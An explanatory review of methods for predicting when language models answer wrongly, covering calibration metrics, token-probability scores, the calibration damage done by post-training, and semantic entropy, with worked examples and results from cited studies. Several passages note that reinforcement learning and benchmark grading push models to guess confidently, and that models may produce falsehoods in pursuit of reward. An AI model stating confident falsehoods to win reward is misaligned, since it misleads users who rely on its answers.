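# Predicting language-model errors from self-evaluation, output uncertainty and internal probes

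## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. Some of its answers to questions are wrong, and wrong answers are usually as fluent as right ones. Error prediction is the attempt to identify the wrong answers from the text the model produces, the probabilities it computes for that text, or the numbers inside the model. A working predictor would let a system withhold doubtful answers or estimate the risk of using them. Researchers also call this problem uncertainty quantification or hallucination detection, where a hallucination is a plausible falsehood.

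*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. Under identical instructions, the model sometimes gives that answer and sometimes gives KRAS G12D, a different mutant. Suppose ten runs produce G12C seven times and G12D three times.

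One could predict any of three things. The first is whether a particular answer is right. The runs that ended in G12C are right and the others are wrong, so the prediction has to differ from run to run. The second is the model's success rate on the question, here 0.7, which depends on the question and the model but not on which answer a particular run gave. The third is whether a statement is true, regardless of who or what wrote it. For example, the statement "sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" is false even if the model never gave that answer.

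Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) likewise separate scores for a question paired with an answer from scores for a question alone in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already built one of each in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a particular answer is correct. P(IK), for "probability that I know", is a trained estimate, from the question alone, that the model will answer correctly, and they check it against the share of sampled answers that are right. They note that P(True) concerns the world, since outside standards decide whether an answer is right even when the model wrote it, while P(IK) concerns the model.

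Every answer is also a statement, so predicting whether an answer is correct differs from predicting whether a statement is true only in where the examples come from. An error predictor is tested on the model's own answers. A truth probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, is usually trained on true and false statements that somebody compiled, many of which the model would never have produced. The model's own mistakes are harder to detect because they are falsehoods to which it assigned a high probability; Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" may therefore still miss the model's own mistakes.

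Error prediction grew out of older work on calibrated forecasts and on classifiers that decline to answer. Truth probing began separately, with the question of whether a model's internals carry a signal of truth independent of its output. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues still listed truthfulness and "eliciting latent knowledge" as topics related to self-knowledge, their own subject, but distinct from it.

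### What a model exposes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, called the hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. To turn logits into probabilities, it divides each one by the temperature, exponentiates it, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely, and at temperature 0 the model always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

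Temperature therefore changes the success rate, which is one of the things to be predicted. If G12C and G12D were single tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the ratio between them would be squared, and the same model would answer correctly about 84% of the time. A success rate is hard to interpret without its temperature. Kadavath and colleagues use a temperature of 1.

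The signals a user can draw on depend on what the provider exposes. A user who has only the text of one answer can use only its stated confidence, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides into explicit numbers and hedging language. Sampling repeated answers takes more computation but no further access, and it lets the user also measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, developed by Farquhar and colleagues, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. They used a discrete version, which needs only the number of answers in each group, on GPT-4 because that model did not expose output probabilities when they ran the experiments.

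The next level is access to token probabilities. *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for these methods, places the probability of the answer, the standard form of semantic entropy and P(True) at this level, and warns that they work only where the API returns probabilities. The deepest level is access to hidden states, which both probes and trained heads, such as the one behind P(IK), need. Using a trained head also means adding an output to the model and training it. In practice, only developers and people running models with public weights can use probes or trained heads.

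Papers differ in which of these levels of access they call "white-box". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies the term to any method that uses logits or internal states, whereas *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses it for access to the internal states themselves. It is better to keep the levels separate, because a user who can obtain token probabilities may not have access to hidden states.

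### Calibration and discrimination

In a hypothetical example, a model gives one answer to each of 1,000 questions, and 700 of the answers are right. Predictor A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Predictor B gives each right answer 0.95 and each wrong answer 0.90.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.90 |
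| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.305 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.245 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of the answers given a 70% probability of being right, 70% should be right. Predictor A is perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scale of the scores. Predictor B discriminates perfectly, while Predictor A does not discriminate at all.

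AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The example contains 700 × 300 = 210,000 such pairs. Predictor B orders every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Predictor A ties on every pair. The definition in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts a tie as half, so Predictor A's AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins and, read literally, would give Predictor A zero. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for stated confidence and agreement among samples, which often track correctness without being usable as probabilities.

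Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Predictor A's predictions all fall in one bin, which has no gap. For Predictor B, the right answers contribute 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and the wrong ones 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27, for an ECE of 0.305. That figure assumes 0.90 and 0.95 land in different bins. If a single bin from 0.90 to 1.00 holds both, its average confidence is 0.935, its accuracy is 0.7, and the ECE falls to 0.235. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions; *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten of equal width and reports the equal-count version as a check. Because the choice of bins changes the score, small differences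 in ECE between papers are somewhat suspect.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Predictor A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Predictor B scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.90², or about 0.245, which is a worse score than A's even though A cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

*EpiCaR* (2026) mentions a decomposition that explains why. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution (how far the predictor sorts answers into groups with different accuracy), plus an uncertainty term fixed by the data. With 70% of answers right, the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both predictors. Predictor A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21. Predictor B has the greatest possible resolution, 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty term and leaves only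 calibration error. Some labelled answers would be enough to show that 0.95 should be replaced with 1 and 0.90 with 0, which would bring Predictor B's Brier score to zero. Adjusting Predictor A's output in this way wouldn't help, because it gives every answer the same probability.

The combination of zero ECE and chance-level AUROC, which *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a degenerate case, arises quite naturally. In the sotorasib example, a perfect estimate of the model's success rate gives each of the ten answers 0.7, exactly as Predictor A does. Any score computed from the question alone is the same for every answer to that question, so it cannot distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones, though across many questions it can discriminate well by separating easy ones from hard ones. Orgad and colleagues raise the same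 objection to probes that read the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced an answer.

All of these numbers depend on a judgement of whether each answer is correct. Researchers usually compare the answer with a reference answer, using either a matching rule or another language model as the grader. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the grader, excluded refusals, and found one disagreement with human judgement in 300 cases. Grading can be this accurate for short factual answers, but longer answers are harder to grade.

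### Answering only above a threshold

Selective answering means giving an answer only when its score exceeds a threshold and abstaining otherwise. With Predictor B and a threshold of 0.92, a system gives all 700 right answers and withholds all 300 wrong ones. Predictor A gives every answer the same score, so the system can only give all of them or none. Predictor B is therefore the useful one for abstention, but Predictor A is better for estimating risk, because its scores correctly imply that 300 of the 1,000 answers will be wrong, while Predictor B's imply only 65.

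Abstention also needs calibrated confidence when there are no labelled answers for tuning the threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.8, a mistake loses 4 points. Predictor A always abstains and scores 0. Predictor B answers everything and averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per question, but would average 0.7 if its threshold were moved to 0.92. So a signal with high AUROC can do harm until its scale is calibrated, and the calibration has to hold on new questions.

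Some studies directly score the decision to accept or reject an answer. Kadavath and colleagues compare accuracy on all answers with accuracy on those whose P(True) exceeds 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues reject a growing share of the most uncertain questions, plot the accuracy on the rest, and report the area under that curve.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, argues that researchers should judge confidence signals by whether they improve decisions, not by how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which is what AUROC measures. He used such signals to weight votes among eight sampled answers, and none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. This is a fair warning about AUROC, but voting compares answers to the same question, so a signal that only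 separates easy questions from hard ones can't improve it. The same signal could still be a good guide to when to abstain.

### Confabulations and consistent errors

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Farquhar and colleagues call such answers confabulations because they are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The three G12D answers about sotorasib are also confabulations.

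Suppose instead that a model has learned from text that repeats a common mistake, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Asked ten times, it answers "Sydney" ten times, each time with high probability. This is a consistent error. Comparing samples reveals the invented birthday but not the mistake about Sydney, because all the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when outputs are systematically wrong.

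Papers define consistent errors differently. Tan and colleagues count an error as consistent only if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Orgad and colleagues draw 30 samples at temperature 1 and require the same wrong answer in at least half of them. A wrong answer that appears in 20 of 30 samples would pass the second test but probably fail the first, so rates of consistent error from different papers are not directly comparable.

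Using their strict definition, Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. Consistent errors were also harder to detect. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and 0.46 when all were consistent. The definition nearly guarantees this drop, because consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. The average token probability involves no resampling, so its drop from 0.82 to 0.63 on the same comparison is more informative. The AUROC of probes on hidden states also fell, but by less.

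Writing out reasoning before answering may make the problem worse. Althoubi took two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rate for the smaller model rose from 0.38 to 0.51 with reasoning on, and the rate rose in all ten pairings of model and benchmark. It also rose in all nine comparisons that he could restrict to problems the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. This suggests that the increase did not occur only because reasoning reduced errors and left a different, harder set of problems.

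## Token probabilities as a measure of confidence

A user who can see a model's token probabilities gets a confidence signal without drawing more samples or asking another question. The difficulty is combining them into one number for the whole answer, and the several ways of doing this give quite different results.

### From tokens to an answer

Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib with "KRAS G12C", written as three tokens with these invented probabilities:

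| Token | Probability | Alternative | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS | 0.80 | The (0.20) | 0.500 |
| G12 | 0.95 | an opening bracket (0.05) | 0.199 |
| C | 0.70 | D (0.30) | 0.611 |

The first two alternatives only change the wording. "The" would begin a full sentence, and the bracket would lead to "KRAS (G12C)". Suppose also that the model names G12C in seven out of ten runs, whichever wording it starts with.

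The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.532, and its natural logarithm is −0.631. Each extra token multiplies the product by at most 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones whether or not they are right. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p(y | x)^(1/T) for an answer of T tokens (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*), which is 0.810 here. This is the same as dividing the log-probability by T. Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of the geometric mean and so carries the same information.

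Token entropy describes the model's whole distribution at one step, including the tokens it didn't choose:

hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The example has a mean entropy of 0.437 and a peak entropy of 0.611.

The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. At temperature 1, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, if C has probability 0.7 and D has probability 0.3, the margin of C over D is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The margin is most useful when the answer must be one of two tokens, such as YES and NO. A margin of zero means that the two are equally probable, but zero is the wrong cut-off if the model is biased towards one of them regardless of the question.

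The model names G12C in 70% of runs. The sequence probability, 0.532, is too low because it counts only one wording. The normalised value, 0.810, is too high because it averages the token that decides the answer with two that mostly affect phrasing, and it isn't the probability of any event. Entropy has a similar problem, since the 0.500 at the first token reflects uncertainty about how to begin the sentence, not about the drug.

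### Why next-token training calibrates tokens but not answers

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a particular token follows a certain kind of context 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 0.7 and gives a single alternative 0.3. The average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the loss to 0.673, the minimum. Training therefore tends to correct mismatches between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies wherever the model can recognise the kind of context.

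Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above some probability threshold by a factor s, then normalizing so that all the probabilities sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has size δ, the gap between the total probability that the model gives those responses and their total probability in the training distribution. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss, so a model capable of that change hasn't reached a minimum. The condition δ = 0 is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold and even a model that gives every response the same probability satisfies it.

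Training calibrates the probability that text continues in a certain way. This differs from the probability that an answer is correct, partly because text can repeat a mistake, as in the Sydney example.

The probability of a string can understate the chance that the answer is right, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues use the example of the first US president, where "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right. If a model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.5 and "George Washington" 0.4, it has put a total of 0.9 on the right answer. This problem remains even if the token probabilities are perfectly calibrated as predictions of text.

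In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask whether the total probability of all wordings of an answer is calibrated. They estimate it by sampling 50 answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share in the largest group as the confidence. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when the loss can't be lowered by a certain kind of adjustment, such as making all wordings of the largest group's answer a little less likely whenever that group has 70% of the samples. A model that writes token by token can make such an adjustment only if it can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to give each answer. They conjecture that pretraining will find the adjustment when that prediction is easy to learn, and they support this with proofs of weaker claims.

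The experiments fit fairly well with the idea that a model is calibrated when it can predict its distribution of answers before it starts writing. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, nearly all the base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, where a model usually can't predict its final answer at the start, were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Researchers also trained small add-on modules to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, and the models whose answers were easiest to predict this way were also better calibrated.

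Calibration doesn't prevent errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it makes some of them unavoidable. They imagine a test made up half of valid responses and half of random plausible errors, and use the model as a classifier that accepts a response if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid responses, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

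For a birthday that the training data doesn't contain, there are 364 wrong dates and no pattern from which to infer the right one. The misclassification rate is then high, the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is small, and the miscalibration term, δ, is small for a calibrated model, so a calibrated model must often produce wrong dates. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also shows that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same inequality, a model that avoids these errors, for example by saying "I don't know", must be miscalibrated as a model of its training text.

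This result isn't so bad for error prediction. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday should spread its probability over many dates, so any wrong date it samples will have a low probability. But low probability won't reveal errors that the model copied from its training text.

### Multiple-choice questions

According to Kadavath and colleagues, early studies of language models, such as Desai and Durrett (2020) and Jiang and colleagues (2021), typically found that raw probabilities needed adjustment before they were well calibrated.

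Kadavath and colleagues got better results in 2022 with larger models and a different format. They tested base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on several sets of multiple-choice questions, including BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The prompt labelled the options with letters, and the probability of each letter served as the model's confidence in that option. This avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer, because each option corresponds to one token and the prompt lists all the options before the model answers. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model writes out its chosen option in full.

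The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. But there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on a task it was bad at.

Later evidence on model size is mixed. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when a model gave its chosen answer to a US medical licensing question a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 55%, though the two models may well differ in more than size. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between base models' accuracy and their calibration on open questions, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. They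 note that the earlier trend concerned next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which is a different kind of calibration.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy dropped and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against the new option, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. The new option requires a model to judge whether any of the answers is right, rather than only weigh them against each other. That judgment is closer to what error prediction needs.

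### After post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which still uses the cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When the reward reflects human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

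Reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one pushes a model towards certainty about its best guess. Suppose again that one answer is right 60% of the time and its only alternative 40% of the time. A model that gives the first answer with probability q earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) points on average, which is highest at q = 1, whereas the cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.6.

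Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an RLHF version of their models and found it badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three evaluations. Dividing all logits by 2.5 turns a probability of 0.95 between two options into about 0.76, but the more probable option stays the same. With two options, AUROC also stays the same because every margin shrinks by the same factor. This correction suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between options without reordering them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't fix.

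Newer models show the same damage. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They ran the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the markup that presents text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The ECE values were:

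| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy in every case, but it also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.22, so the models' probabilities became a worse guide to how often they were right. About five-sixths of the rise in ECE was present before the chat template was applied. After post-training, the larger model in each family had the lower ECE. The paper cites work suggesting two possible causes. Reward models may favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, and optimising for human preferences may concentrate probability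 on the preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that might be right.

Not all post-training makes a model significantly miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: Mistral 7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The third was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. This supports their theory, because only the third model's training had moved away from cross-entropy loss.

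Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in reasoning models. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether an answer is right. It traces the overconfidence of the final answer token to the reasoning before it. That reasoning already supports the answer, so a high probability may mean little more than that the answer follows from it.

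Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the persistence of confident errors. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and only WildBench gave partial credit for admitting ignorance. They want the main benchmarks to state confidence targets and penalize wrong answers, because a separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess on all the others. This argument explains why models guess, but not directly why their probabilities are wrong, since a model could answer every question and still have accurate probabilities. It would also explain the wrong probabilities if developers used the same scores as rewards.

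Several groups are trying to repair or prevent the damage to calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes temperature adjustment as still widely used, but proposes training the model and its calibration parameters together, with one objective that suppresses overconfidence and another that preserves task accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration without lower accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration, at least on easy tasks like these.

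It is hard to tell how well calibrated the leading commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. Most of the detailed evidence since then comes from open-weight models of 72 billion parameters or fewer.

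### Ranking answers by loss and entropy

A miscalibrated score can still separate right answers from wrong ones. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tested three such scores. The simplest was the model's average loss per token (the length-normalised log-probability with its sign reversed) on a single answer generated at temperature 0. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, right answers tended to have lower loss. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model did poorly on every problem where the loss was high. They averaged the loss because harder programming problems need longer answers, so total loss would partly have reflected answer length.

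The second score was the entropy of the answer distribution, estimated by sampling 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and averaging −log p(A | Q), the negative log-probability of answer A given question Q. The idea was that a model would keep giving the same answer if it knew it and make up different ones if it didn't. On TriviaQA, entropy was lower for the questions that the model got right. On HumanEval, however, the AUROC of this score fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs, so their entropy could be high even when their answers were right.

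The third score, the average loss on 30 sampled answers placed one after another in a single prompt, also got worse on HumanEval as models got larger. They concluded that entropy wasn't a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models. The problem is that the score, like sequence probability, treats different strings as different answers even when they mean the same thing, as with "Washington" and "George Washington".

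More recent work asks whether an average throws away useful information about a single answer. An answer with one very uncertain token and many certain ones can have the same mean entropy as an answer that is slightly uncertain throughout. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) collect the token entropies from a set of answers that a grader has judged free of hallucination. From these they build a function F, where F(z) is the share of tokens with entropy no greater than z. A new answer's score is

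√(F(mean entropy) × F(peak entropy))

and a high score suggests a hallucination. If F were 0.80 at the mean entropy of the KRAS example and 0.88 at its peak, the score would be about 0.84. There is also a version that needs no grader and builds F from all the answers, on the assumption that most of them are right.

One study tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. The token entropies of right and wrong answers differed significantly in 72 combinations, and in all 80 after the study subtracted each group's mean so that only the shape of the distribution could differ. The study concludes that shape carries a signal of its own, but the subtraction may have created some of the difference, because token entropies often cluster near zero and subtracting two different means moves those clusters apart. The test also pools thousands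 of tokens and treats them as independent, which makes even small differences significant.

The improvement in AUROC is small. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models with full results in the main text, the version without a grader beat length-normalised entropy in 10 of 16 comparisons. The differences ranged from −0.013 to +0.021, smaller than the stated uncertainty of most of the individual scores. The AUROC of the version without a grader ranged from 0.57 to 0.79, depending on the dataset. These figures come from the same answers used to build F, so results on new answers could be somewhat lower.

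Across all 80 combinations, the method's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of several methods that need repeated samples, and it takes less compute. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well on answers of fewer than ten tokens, and many factual answers are that short. It also can't detect an error that a model makes with full confidence, because the token entropies then look like those of a correct answer.

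## Semantic entropy: disagreement in meaning across repeated answers

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, so that differences in wording, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", do not count as disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. The method needs no training or labelled answers.

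### How the calculation works

The first two steps are to sample several answers to one question, usually ten, and to test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" entail each other, so they go in the same group. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a form of KRAS", but the reverse doesn't hold, so they go in different groups. The test includes the question because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything.

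A second language model makes these judgements. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that labels a pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it matches and starts a new one if it matches none.

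Each group C then needs a probability. If the model's token probabilities are available, this is the total probability of the sampled answers s in the group, divided by the total for all sampled answers to the question x:

P(C) = Σ p(s | x) over s in C ÷ Σ p(s | x) over all samples

If only the text is available, it is the group's share of the M samples:

P(C) = (number of answers in C) ÷ M

In both cases the semantic entropy is

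SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over the groups

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked which planet has the most known moons:

| Group | Answers | Share | −share × log(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Jupiter | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Uranus | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, using natural logarithms. If all ten answers are worded differently, their count-based string entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The string entropy would still be 2.30 if all ten named Saturn in different words, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

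The probability-weighted version works similarly. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The string entropy is 0.94, and merging the first two answers reduces it to 0.33. In the *Nature* version, p(s | x) is length-normalised, so it isn't a true probability, and the weighted and count-based formulas can give different results even with unlimited samples. For example, if a one-token answer and a two-token answer each come up half the time, the weighted formula assigns them weights of 0.41 and 0.59.

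The 2023 and 2024 papers also estimate the entropy differently. Kuhn and colleagues took a plain average of −log P(C) over the groups. This gives 1.34 for the planet example, because the single Uranus answer counts as much as the six Saturn answers. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as in the formula above.

Seven of the ten answers to the sotorasib question name G12C and three name G12D, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.61. This equals the token entropy at the token that decided between the two in the earlier example, so grouping the answers by meaning has removed the uncertainty about phrasing. Like any score for a whole question, semantic entropy doesn't show which of the ten answers are wrong.

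### Evidence from question answering

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. Counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

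The *Nature* study tested six chat or instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. It used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary-school mathematics (SVAMP). The models answered each question in a single sentence. They were not given the passages that accompany some questions, because with the passages they made too few mistakes to study.

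For each question, Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1. They sampled another answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. They therefore tested how well the entropy of the ten samples predicted whether a separate, nearly greedy answer was right.

They compared semantic entropy with three other signals. Naive entropy is the entropy of the length-normalised probabilities of the strings, without grouping. The second was P(True), with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. The third was a supervised classifier, a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the model's final hidden state. The average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset were:

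| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was stable across model families and sizes, at 0.78 to 0.81, and the count-based version performed about as well as the weighted one. The hidden-state classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, which semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training data. But the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset, so this was a fairly weak test of what hidden states can predict.

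Semantic entropy again beat the baselines on selective answering, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate. That area also depends on the model's accuracy before any answers are rejected, so it is less suitable than AUROC for comparing models.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their claims errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. But their labels count every kind of wrong answer, so they regard the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. This is fair, but a user who wants to avoid all errors needs the figure for all errors, which depends on how many of a model's mistakes are confabulations.

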